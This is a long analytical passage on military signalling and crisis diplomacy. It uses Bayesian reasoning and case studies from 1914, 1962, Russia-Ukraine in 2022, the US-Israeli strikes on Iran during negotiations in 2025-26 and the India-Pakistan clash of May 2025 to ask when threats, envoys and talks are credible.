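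China in 1950 is the best candidate for a case where a costlier signal would have worked, because Acheson said what was missing. A public ultimatum, or an open deployment across the Yalu River before American troops reached the 38th parallel, would have been harder to dismiss. But China also wanted surprise, and a government that means to win a battle has good reason to withhold a signal that might prevent it. Chinese troops crossed the river at night and hid by day. They attacked in late October and early November and then broke off, and their commander, Peng Dehuai, used the lull to lure the advancing Americans into a trap. General Douglas MacArthur resumed his offensive on 24 November.

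A slightly higher cost might have had no effect. In Quek's later survey, people rated a threat with a small sunk cost slightly less believable than one with none. The difference could be due to chance, but it also fits Fearon's conjecture that the other side takes a half-hearted signal as evidence that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a full one.

Johnson's pause might have been more convincing if he had also stopped sending troops. He came closer to this on 31 March 1968, when he halted the bombing of most of the North, gave up running for re-election and held back most of the reinforcements his generals wanted. Hanoi agreed within days to preliminary talks, but it had just suffered terrible losses in its own major offensive, so Johnson's larger concession is only one possible reason it agreed. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on reassurance, argues that cost alone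 cannot explain which of an adversary's signals policymakers believe, and the experiments on conciliatory gestures suggest the same.

A costlier signal would have helped least where the receiver already believed the threat but expected to lose more by giving in than by fighting. In 1965, the United States could have changed Hanoi's decision only by demanding less or doing much more damage, and doing more damage would have changed the war itself as well as Hanoi's beliefs about it. With Saddam in January 1991, a better assurance was more promising than a costlier threat, because half a million troops had already made the threat about as costly as it could be.

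In July 1990, a costlier signal might well have deterred Saddam Hussein from invading Kuwait. American troops there would have been hard to overlook and dangerous to attack. But Kuwait had not asked for them, and the United States had not decided to fight.

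## Can a government tell real negotiation from cover for an attack?

Two days before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, delegations from the two countries met in Jeddah. Until the invasion, the meeting and the Iraqi troops on the border could equally well have meant that Saddam Hussein was pressuring a rich neighbour for money, as several Arab leaders believed, or that he was finishing his preparations for war.

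A government that wants concessions masses forces to make its threat believable and sends someone to negotiate. A government that has decided to attack needs the same forces and may use talks to lull its target.

### What an envoy's visit is worth as evidence

By Bayes' rule, an observer should learn little from such a visit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that its rival plans to attack. Rivals that plan to attack send an envoy 80 percent of the time, and those that plan to bargain do so 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 such crises, 300 attackers would send 240 envoys and 700 bargainers would send 630. Attackers account for 240 of the 870 visits, so a visit lowers the observer's estimate from 30 percent to about 28 percent.

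Now suppose the observer sees an expensive preparation that is of little use without a war, such as moving blood supplies to field hospitals. If this happens before 60 percent of attacks and in 10 percent of other crises, 180 of the 250 crises in which it occurs end in attack, and the estimated chance of an attack rises to 72 percent.

| What the observer sees | Chance if the rival will attack | Chance if it is bargaining | New estimate of an attack |
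|---|---|---|---|
| Forces massing | 95% | 70% | 37% |
| An envoy | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| A preparation useful mainly in war | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| No such preparation | 40% | 90% | 16% |

If the massing of forces and the envoy's visit are independent pieces of evidence, together they give a probability of 34 percent, close to the observer's initial estimate.

An attacker who knows what the observer is looking for will try to hide it. If concealment cuts the chance of seeing the preparation before an attack from 60 percent to 20, seeing nothing lowers the estimated chance of an attack only to 28 percent instead of 16, so a week with no visible preparation is hardly more reassuring than the arrival of an envoy.

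The observer also has to decide how to act on an estimate like this. If a surprise attack would do 40 units of avoidable damage, a precaution that prevents the damage but has drawbacks equal to 2 units is worth taking whenever the chance of attack is above 5 percent. If the drawbacks equal 20 units, the precaution is worth taking only when the chance is above 50 percent. A government can therefore sensibly move its leaders to a shelter while refusing to mobilise the country.

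The example leaves out governments that have not decided whether to attack. Such a government may be serious about both preparing an attack and negotiating, and choose between them at the last moment.

### Russia and Ukraine, November 2021 to February 2022

In the autumn of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine for the second time that year. At the start of November, President Biden sent William Burns, then director of the CIA, to Moscow to say that Washington knew what Russia was planning and to warn of the consequences. Burns spoke to Vladimir Putin by telephone because Putin was in Sochi. Putin did not try to deny the planning, and Burns told Biden afterwards that he was more worried than before the trip. The visit did not deter Russia, but it gave Washington evidence about Putin's intentions that satellites could not provide.

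On 17 December 2021 Russia published draft treaties with the United States and NATO. They would have ruled out Ukrainian membership of the alliance and removed the forces that its older members had sent to eastern Europe since 1997. A government might open with such demands to bargain hard, or to get a refusal it could use to justify an attack. Russia's response to a smaller offer was better evidence of its intentions. In written replies on 26 January, the United States and NATO rejected the main demands but proposed talks on missiles and military exercises. Russia answered on 17 February that Washington had ignored its central points, and it kept building up its forces. This made it more likely that Russia wanted a pretext, though a stubborn bargainer could have given the same answer.

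Meanwhile, the American and British governments published intelligence at a rate that surprised even their allies. In early December American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Over the next two months the two governments accused Russia of plotting a staged attack as a pretext, choosing a puppet leader for Kyiv and preparing a fake video of an atrocity. They rarely showed their evidence because that might have exposed their sources. Many people also remembered what they had said about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

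On 15 February 2022, Russia's defence ministry announced that some units were returning to base and released footage of departing tanks. An American official said the next day that Russia had instead added as many as 7,000 troops. On 20 February, Belarus announced that Russian forces due to leave after a joint exercise would stay. Announcing a withdrawal, unlike carrying one out, did not hurt a government that was about to attack. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The American secretary of state had been due to meet his Russian counterpart in Geneva that day, but had cancelled on 22 February.

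The governments watching disagreed partly because they had seen different evidence and partly because they interpreted their shared evidence differently. American and British officials had intelligence about Russia's planning. Even so, Biden did not say until 18 February that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade, and his officials had previously distinguished between preparing an invasion and deciding to launch it.

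French intelligence gave more weight to how much an invasion would harm Russia. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right, and that his own services had thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. President Macron and Chancellor Scholz both went to Moscow in February to seek a settlement. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

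President Zelensky complained in late January that foreign warnings were causing panic. He told *The Washington Post* that August that a public alarm would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month and sent people fleeing before the attack. His public calm is therefore poor evidence of what he believed. Some Ukrainian officials also thought the Russian force was too small to occupy the country.

Much of this sceptical reasoning was sound. The war did Russia great harm, and its army was too small to take Kyiv. But the sceptics wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. Observers can infer a rival's intentions from whether an attack would be sensible only if the rival is well informed.

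Russia's negotiator may not have known whether Putin would accept a deal. In September 2022 Reuters reported, citing three people close to the Russian leadership, that Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak had reached a provisional deal with Kyiv that would keep Ukraine out of NATO, but that Putin had rejected it and gone on with the invasion. The Kremlin denied this. If the report is right, Kyiv could not have judged what Putin would do from Kozak's sincerity.

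### Bombs between rounds of talks

Iran has twice been attacked when another round of talks was already scheduled. In 2025 President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, held five rounds with Iranian negotiators, according to a statement by the British foreign secretary (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The sixth was due in Oman on 15 June. Israel attacked on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

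The next crisis began with protests in Iran at the end of that year. The government killed thousands of people to put them down. According to Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026), Trump came close to ordering strikes on 14 January 2026. He held back, ordered a large build-up in the region and began secretly planning a joint operation with Israel. Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, then held talks with Iranian officials through Omani mediators, on 6 February in Muscat and on 17 and 26 February in Geneva. The two sides arranged technical talks in Vienna for 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes.

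In the days before the attack, American statements pointed towards diplomacy. *Trump, Netanyahu end meeting without Iran agreement* (Sobhan, 2026) reported on 12 February that Trump, after meeting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had "insisted that negotiations with Iran continue". Trump told Congress on 24 February that he preferred a diplomatic solution, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Netanyahu had told Trump the day before that speech that Khamenei and his advisers would meet above ground on Saturday morning. American officials told Axios that Trump deliberately avoided dwelling on Iran in the speech so as not to drive Khamenei into hiding (*The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East*, 2026).

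This conflicted with the threat the envoys were delivering. American officials say they explicitly warned the Iranians of strikes if the talks did not progress quickly. The United States needed Iran to believe that warning in order to extract concessions, but it also needed Khamenei to doubt that an attack was close so that he could be caught above ground. An Israeli intelligence official told Axios that the Iranians "were arrogant and thought he wouldn't take action". Another said the two allies had wanted to signal that no strike was imminent. If both remarks are accurate, Iran's disbelief was partly what the planners had been trying to achieve.

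Khamenei had less excuse than most targets of deception, because his country had been deceived in the same way eight months earlier. Moving him underground would have taken much less effort than mobilising an army, so even a modest chance of attack justified it. A senior American official expressed surprise that he had not moved.

### When Washington and Israel chose the date

The talks were cover if the two governments had fixed the attack before the last talks and would have gone ahead regardless. On the day of the attack, an unnamed Israeli defence official told Reuters that the operation had been planned for months and that the launch date "was decided weeks ago" (Reuters, *Israel's operation against Iran was coordinated with US, Israeli official says*, 2026; Stewart, Hafezi and AlaaElDin, *Israel and US launch strikes on Iran*, 2026). Taken literally, this means the date was chosen by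 mid-February, before the second round of talks.

Both items seem to rest on the same official. First-day reports also contain errors. Stewart and colleagues, for example, repeated a source's incorrect claim that Khamenei had left Tehran. The evidence for the months of planning is better, because Israel's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, confirmed them on the record in Jewish Insider's *U.S., Israel worked for months on Iran strikes with ‘unprecedented cooperation’* (2026).

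Other accounts of the date differ. Shoval (2026) wrote in *Operation 'Lion's Roar'* that the allies settled the precise timing only in the last few days. The Jerusalem Post reported that they had set the date well in advance but that most of Israel's security cabinet received final confirmation on Friday morning. Axios gave the most detailed chronology in *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026). It reported that planners prepared to strike on 21 February, four days after the second round, but delayed the attack for a week because of bad weather and coordination problems.

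Israel's plans had already changed several times. Its defence minister, Israel Katz, said Israel had first meant to strike in the middle of 2026, according to Dawn's *Israel initially planned to strike Iran in mid-2026* (2026). He also said the killing of Khamenei was approved at a closed security meeting the previous November, according to The Statesman's *Khamenei killing was no spur-of-the-moment strike* (2026).

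Most of these statements are compatible if the allies chose a date provisionally and Trump kept the power to cancel. Axios reports that he gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on Friday 27 February, after Witkoff and Kushner had reported from Geneva that the talks were making no progress. An early date therefore doesn't prove that no offer could have stopped the attack.

Israeli officials disagreed about whether the talks were genuine. One told Axios that the last round was meant to pass the time until the new attack date and keep the Iranians believing in diplomacy. Another said the talks were genuine and that serious progress could have led Trump to postpone the attack again. Two American officials also denied that the talks were a ruse, but admitted that the envoys expected little from them.

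American officials have reason to deny a deception, because they will need other governments to receive their envoys, while an Israeli official might enjoy taking credit for one. In all the accounts, military preparations continued throughout, and the Geneva meeting helped to hide them, whether or not anyone had arranged it for that purpose.

### How close a deal was

American officials blamed Iran. They told Axios that Iran had turned down free nuclear fuel for life, refused to discuss its missiles or the armed groups it finances, and submitted a seven-page enrichment plan that would give it about five times the capability allowed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. They took this as a sign that Iran was playing for time. Axios warned that its account relied largely on American and allied officials speaking after the strikes.

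Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, who was mediating, flew to Washington on 27 February to ask for more time. He told CBS News that a deal was "within our reach" (*Omani Foreign Minister Badr Albusaidi tells "Face the Nation" a U.S.-Iran deal*). By his account, Iran had agreed to stop accumulating enriched uranium, to dilute what it had and turn it irreversibly into fuel, and to give international inspectors full access once there was an agreement. He believed the two sides could agree on the broad terms the next day and carry them out within three months. After the attack, he said he was dismayed (Oman Observer, *Sayyid Badr says he is dismayed*).

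Albusaidi's encouragement was weak evidence by Kydd's argument about neutral mediators. Iranian officials also had reason to sound hopeful. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said on the day of the last round that an agreement was within reach if the talks kept to Iran's pledge not to build a nuclear weapon.

The British evidence matters more, because Britain was close to the United States and had no wish to flatter Iran. The Guardian's *UK security adviser attended US-Iran talks and judged deal was within reach* (2026) reported that Jonathan Powell, Britain's national security adviser, was in the building for the Geneva talks with his own expert. Its sources said he thought Iran's offer was "surprising" and good enough that a rush to war was unnecessary. A Western diplomat said Iran was "not quite there yet", especially on inspections.

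The next day, a spokesperson for the prime minister said that Powell "was not present in the talks" and that no British team had taken part. *UK security adviser was not part of final US-Iran talks* (MacAskill and Piper, 2026) also quotes the spokesperson as saying that Britain had supported Witkoff and Kushner's approach. The statement that Powell was not present would still be true if he had advised from another room. His reported view also fits what ministers said publicly. The foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Britain had wanted the talks to continue. Keir Starmer had said on 2 March that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the initial strikes because it preferred a negotiated settlement (Starmer, 2026, *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*).

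The Guardian reports that Iran offered to pause uranium enrichment for three to five years, and that the Americans, after consulting Trump, asked for ten. Bombing had already destroyed Iran's means of enrichment, so the disagreement was about later years. But Iran wanted nearly 80 percent of the economic sanctions lifted in return, and the two sides had not agreed on how inspectors would check Iran's promises.

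Drawing on recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's briefings to reporters, Davenport (2026) argues in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* that Witkoff misunderstood the offer. His "more than five times" compared the enrichment level Iran wanted, 20 percent, with the 3.67 percent allowed in 2015. That ratio alone is not much of a guide to how fast Iran could make a bomb, which also depends on how many centrifuges and how much uranium it has. Witkoff treated fuel at a research reactor in Tehran as a secret stockpile, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had listed it in published reports. He also complained that Iran would not discuss missiles, after saying the United States had chosen to leave that subject to governments in the region.

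Davenport writes for an association that campaigns for arms control, and she had only heard descriptions of the Iranian proposal. She does not call it adequate. It included up to 30 cascades of advanced centrifuges for reactors that Iran might never build. She also thinks Trump had probably chosen war before the round ended. Rafael Grossi, the head of the atomic energy agency, was in Geneva as a technical adviser. He said later that there had been no agreement on many issues but that a deal was "maybe" possible.

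Iran seems to have moved further in the talks than the American account suggests, but less far than Albusaidi implied. The United States could have tested the offer by sending experts to Vienna on Monday, and would have lost little by waiting except the chance to kill Khamenei on Saturday. Trump evidently valued that chance more than the information. An Iranian negotiator in Geneva could not have known that the Americans had this reason not to wait, because they had to keep the opportunity secret.

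### The envoys who came afterwards

An attack during negotiations should make the target more suspicious of the next envoy. If Iran's starting estimate of the chance of an attack rose from 30 to 60 percent, the same visit would lower it only to 57 percent. Iran would also trust American assurances less, which would make the assurance dilemma worse.

Yet Iran kept negotiating. It had met Witkoff again in February 2026 despite the strikes of June 2025. After a ceasefire on 8 April, Pakistan hosted talks between Iran and the United States in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) describes them as the two countries' first face-to-face round in 47 years. The talks lasted 21 hours and ended without agreement on the Strait of Hormuz or the nuclear programme. The United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April.

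On 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum that Pakistan and Qatar had brokered. According to the Doha Institute (2026), it provided for ending the fighting, reopening the strait, holding nuclear talks, lifting the American blockade and giving some relief from sanctions. Vice President JD Vance led the American side in the talks that followed, and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, led the Iranian side. Their seniority made it harder for either government to disown what its negotiators said.

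The agreement broke down despite the seniority of its negotiators. OSW (2026) reported that an estimated 100 to 150 ships passed through the strait between 17 and 23 June, but noted that Iran was still charging for passage, apparently in breach of the memorandum. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reported that fighting soon resumed. The 60 days allowed for a final deal ran out on 17 August. By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

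In September, mediators carried messages between the US and Iran for the first time in months, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026). In late October, Vance wrote to Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, that talks to prevent possible American strikes would have to cover the nuclear question, according to Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt*. On 9 November, Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, still saw signs that diplomacy might work. Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران* reports that by early December an American official was saying there were no direct or serious talks.

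Iran's terms for returning to talks show that it distrusts American envoys. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 4 December that "those who claim to be in favour of dialogue attacked us three times" during talks. Two of the three must be the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, and the third is probably the fighting after the June memorandum. The Straits Times' *Iran’s president says country is ready for dialogue with US* lists guarantees against further attacks and compensation for damage among Iran's conditions. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) quotes the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying on 5 December that talks could resume "when we are confident that the American side is serious".

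Distrust left by the earlier attacks is only one possible reason for these demands. Iran was under blockade and its currency had fallen to a record low, but its hold on the strait gave it leverage, so it might have asked for concessions in advance even from a government it trusted. Washington had its own grievances about the charges and the mines in the strait, and said it would not make concessions merely to get Iran to negotiate.

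The number of go-betweens had also become a problem. Qatar dealt mainly with Ghalibaf, Araghchi and Rezaei, while the United Arab Emirates had opened a channel to Ahmad Vahidi, who commands the Revolutionary Guards. On 3 December Vance, Witkoff and Kushner met officials from both Gulf states to make sure both gave Tehran the same message, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026). If the two channels had carried different versions, an Iranian official could reasonably have mistaken confusion for a trick.

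Qatar's latest proposal is meant to reduce how much each side must trust the other. As Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) describes it, the United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen assets, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement it has made with Oman, and nuclear talks would begin only after that. Each side could check the other's steps. But Washington rejects the arrangement with Oman, and none of the steps would stop American aircraft from returning after the inspectors reported their findings.

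Trump has said that he will not decide what to do about Iran before the new year. Iranian officials have little reason to assume they are safe until then, because on 19 June 2025 the White House announced that he would decide within two weeks whether to join Israel's attack, and American bombers took off about two days later.

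## Why some armed crises stopped short of full war

In July 1914, October 1962 and May 2025, rival governments moved or used armed forces to influence each other. The 1914 crisis ended in a world war, the 1962 crisis in a Soviet withdrawal, and the 2025 crisis in a ceasefire after four days of strikes. These military signals may explain the different outcomes, but so may the governments' private messages or the balance of forces.

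### What Hoyos brought back from Berlin

After the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia but needed German protection against Russia. The Austrian foreign minister sent his private secretary, Alexander Hoyos, to Berlin with a letter from the emperor. On 5 July the Austrian ambassador there telegraphed that Vienna could "rely upon Germany's full support", as quoted in WWI Today.

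Hoyos was one of the leading hawks in his ministry. He told a German official that Austria meant to partition Serbia, a statement his government later disowned as his personal opinion. His mission secured the promise Vienna wanted, but because the promise was secret, it encouraged Austria to attack without giving Russia a clear reason to hold back.

Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, notes that some historians see Germany's promise as an attempt to start a European war, and others as an attempt to confine the war to the Balkans. According to his article for 1914-1918-online, German leaders expected Austria to strike at once, before the other powers could react. Instead, Austria waited until 23 July to send Serbia an ultimatum and until 28 July to declare war.

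On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Britain could stay out of a war between Austria and Russia, but probably not one that also involved Germany and France. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg spent that night urging Vienna to stop after occupying Belgrade and negotiate. The warning evidently affected him, but Austria was already at war. Grey could hardly have promised to fight much sooner, because most of the British cabinet was still against it. Not everyone in Berlin wanted a settlement, either. On 30 July the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise against Russia.

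### When mobilising meant attacking

Russian ministers first planned to mobilise only against Austria, hoping to save Serbia without alarming Germany. Their generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one if Germany joined in. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm, and ordered it again the next day.

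Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that the Russian army could stay mobilized for weeks without crossing the border. The tsar gave Kaiser Wilhelm his "solemn word" that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks continued. Both men may have been sincere, but Germany's war plan left little time to test their assurances.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. It planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, so its chances fell with each day that Russia mobilised ahead of it. Russia could mobilise, wait and bargain, but Germany's plan required its troops to seize the railway junction of Liège, in neutral Belgium, within days of mobilising.

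On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and declared war the next day. German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, the third day of their own mobilisation, and Britain declared war that night.

The German timetable was less fixed than it looked. On 1 August 1914, Wilhelm asked to send the whole army east after a mistaken report that Britain might keep France neutral. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general who had run the army's railway section later insisted that he could have redirected the troops. The general staff had created much of the difficulty in 1913, when it stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign.

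Marc Trachtenberg argued in a 1990 article that leaders on both sides knew what mobilisation meant. Bethmann had warned Sazonov on 29 July that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilise, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. If he is right, Russia knowingly risked war rather than simply sending a signal that Germany misread. German generals also expected Russia to be much stronger by 1917, and Moltke had said in spring 1914 that Germany should fight soon. This is Powell's problem of the rising rival, which a clearer signal would not have solved. The mobilisation timetables explain why the last steps took only days better than they explain why governments took them.

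### A blockade that left time for an answer

When Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, most of his advisers favoured an air strike. He chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. It put pressure on Khrushchev without killing anyone and left him time to respond, though it could not remove the missiles already there. By the time it took effect on 24 October, Khrushchev had ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back. The next day, Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through.

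The quarantine of Cuba came with a nuclear alert. On 24 October the Strategic Air Command went to the highest alert level short of war, and its commander sent instructions to his bases uncoded so that Soviet listeners could hear them. The alert made the threat easier to believe, but it also put great strain on thousands of people in charge of weapons.

On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On 27 October he also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In the traditional account, which History News Network summarises, Robert Kennedy suggested accepting the first offer and ignoring the second.

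But Robert Kennedy answered the second offer in private. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) describes the two men's talk on the night of 27 October. Kennedy said that an unarmed US reconnaissance plane had just been shot down over Cuba, and that shooting back would start "a chain reaction" that would be very hard to stop. He added that some generals, and others, were "itching for a fight". If the Soviet Union removed its missiles, he said, the United States would end the quarantine and promise not to invade.

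When Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey, Robert Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing them. He said the president needed four or five months to remove the Jupiter missiles and could say nothing publicly, because a unilateral announcement would split NATO. He asked for an answer by the next day, but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum".

The message combined a threat, an assurance and a concession. The threat was the kind Schelling said leaves something to chance, because the president was warning of a war he might be unable to prevent. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy was very upset and that he had never seen him like this, which a letter could not have conveyed. But this is only Dobrynin's account, and Kennedy had reason to exaggerate the pressure from the generals.

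### What Khrushchev had decided before the cable arrived

Soviet records suggest that fear of war mattered more than the Jupiters. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used notes from meetings of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership, in their 1997 book *One Hell of a Gamble*. On 22 October Khrushchev worried that an American attack on Cuba could grow into a big war. On 25 October he told his colleagues to be ready to give up the missiles in return for a promise not to invade. By 27 October he thought an attack less likely, so he also asked for the removal of the Jupiters.

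Khrushchev argued for retreat on 28 October and, by Fursenko and Naftali's account, did so before news of Dobrynin's meeting reached the room. If so, the secret promise to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey cannot explain why he gave way, though it may have made the decision easier to defend. In his memoirs, quoted by the National Security Archive, he called the pledge "symbolic" because the Jupiters "were already obsolete".

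American military superiority also mattered. The United States dominated the Caribbean and could hit the Soviet Union with far more nuclear weapons than the Soviets could fire back. But this was already true when Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba, so the balance of forces alone doesn't explain why he changed his mind. He seems to have become more afraid that Kennedy would use those forces, or lose control of them.

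The United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey by April 1963 as part of the secret bargain that helped end the Cuban missile crisis. The secrecy protected Kennedy at home, but it misled people about why the crisis had ended. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) points out that the ten letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev never mention the bargain, so anyone who read only those letters would have given too much credit to public firmness.

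### Events that neither leader ordered

Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the American U-2 on 27 October without asking Moscow. On the same day, another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory near Alaska. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to escort it home.

American ships off Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Survivors disagree about how close its captain came to using the torpedo. Unredacted quotes Robert Kennedy, who called the minutes when the president heard about using depth charges against submarines "the time of greatest worry to the President".

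Kennedy helped avoid war after the plane was shot down by not ordering the retaliation his advisers had agreed on beforehand. Khrushchev had also ordered his commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission from Moscow. Neither man had such control over what happened aboard the submarine.

### Strikes described as limited, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and suggested India had staged the attack. Shortly after midnight on 7 May India struck nine sites that it said terrorists used. Its spokesperson called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory", according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction of the fighting by Christopher Clary.

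India spared Pakistani military targets, including air defences, to show that its aims were limited. This may have contributed to its loss of several aircraft that night. Pakistan claimed six, and the evidence supports up to four. In signalling theory's terms, India may have incurred a sunk cost to prove its restraint. But two of its targets were in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, which India had not struck since 1971, so its choice of targets was also a threat.

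The Indian and Pakistani governments disagreed about when the May 2025 crisis began. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with experts and former diplomats and officers from both countries. Indians dated the crisis from the Pahalgam attack, so they regarded India's strikes of 7 May as a response, while Pakistanis dated it from the strikes, so they thought India had escalated first.

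The next exchange made this worse. India said Pakistan had attacked fifteen places with drones and missiles on the night of 7–8 May. India hit Pakistani air defences the next morning and said it had answered "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's military denied having attacked, so its public saw India's reply as fresh aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed India might have thought the reply disproportionate, because India had answered attacks on smaller cities by striking Karachi and Lahore, the two largest in Pakistan.

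On the night of 9–10 May, India struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases, with little visible effect. An Indian air marshal said India had decided it was time to "convey some message".

The strike on Nur Khan could have conveyed more than India intended. The headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations is just over a kilometre away. One former Indian officer told McClafferty that hitting a target near a nuclear site was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others denied any nuclear purpose. Pakistani officials could have seen the strike as preparation for destroying their command system, which would have given them a reason to use their weapons before losing them, though nobody outside the Pakistani government has shown that they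 did.

### Who stopped the fighting

On 8 May Vice President Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he phoned Prime Minister Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. News reports cited alarming intelligence but disagreed about what it was. The Stimson Center paper notes that Vance called before the strike on Nur Khan, so the strike cannot have been what first alarmed Washington.

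The following timetable for 10 May, in Indian time, comes from the same paper and McClafferty's chronology. Some of the times are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30–3:00 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan |
| 8:00 a.m. | Reuters reports that Pakistan has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons; the defence minister later denies it |
| By 8:30 a.m. | Secretary of State Marco Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
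| 9:15 a.m. | Pakistan's head of military operations calls his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| 1:15 p.m. | The two officers speak |
| 3:30 p.m. | They agree to a ceasefire from 5:00 p.m. |
| 5:25 p.m. | President Trump announces the ceasefire and says the United States mediated it |
| 6:00 p.m. | India announces it without mentioning the United States |

An analyst interviewed by The Diplomat (2025) argued that India and Pakistan probably negotiated the truce themselves and that Washington was urging them to do something they were already willing to do. Clary gives the United States a major role, especially in the final hours. These two accounts overlap more than the official ones do. Rubio seems to have obtained Pakistan's consent to seek a ceasefire and told India about it, while Indian and Pakistani officers settled it on their own hotline. According to ORF America's *2025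 India-Pakistan Crisis*, India insisted on the hotline because it rejects outside mediation over Kashmir, and it calls the result only an "understanding".

The order of events doesn't show whether American persuasion or Indian military pressure prompted Pakistan's first call, because both came just before it. Neither explains why India stopped when it seemed to be ahead. India had already said it would stop if Pakistan did, and it could claim to have punished terrorism. Pakistan could claim to have shot down Indian jets and hit back. Each government could tell its public that it had won, so neither had to accept a humiliating retreat.

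In June 2025, *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare, 2025) reported that the ceasefire had broken down within hours but then held. The next crisis may be worse, however, because India thinks it proved that it can use conventional force despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan thinks it proved the opposite. One of McClafferty's interviewees warned that the next confrontation "will not start from zero".

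### The three crises compared

| | July 1914 | October 1962 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Russian mobilisation, first planned against Austria alone | Naval quarantine and nuclear alert | Missile and drone strikes |
| Channel | Hoyos between allies; ambassadors and royal telegrams between adversaries | Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, alongside the leaders' letters | Military hotline and American telephone calls |
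| Way out offered | Austria would stop in Belgrade and negotiate; it did not agree | A public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove the Jupiters | Both would stop, and each could claim victory |
| Accidents | A mistaken report from London briefly led Wilhelm to halt the western advance | A plane shot down without orders, another off course, a submarine forced up | No known accident changed the course of events, but false reports spread widely |
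| Outcome | World war | Soviet missiles withdrawn | Ceasefire, with fewer than 200 dead |

Adversaries could talk privately in all three crises, but only in 1962 and 2025 did both sides accept an arrangement that let them stop. Having time to pause also helped. Kennedy could keep ships at sea for another day, and India could stop after a night of strikes, whereas Germany's plan in 1914 turned mobilisation into an invasion.

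Three cases chosen for their endings can't prove that either difference was the cause. Both crises that stopped short of full war involved two nuclear powers, while nobody had nuclear weapons in 1914. Fear of nuclear war might have produced the restraint, the talks and the compromise. The 1914 crisis also drew in five great powers with competing alliances, which made any settlement harder. The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 showed that a private channel with a proposed deal isn't enough to prevent war.

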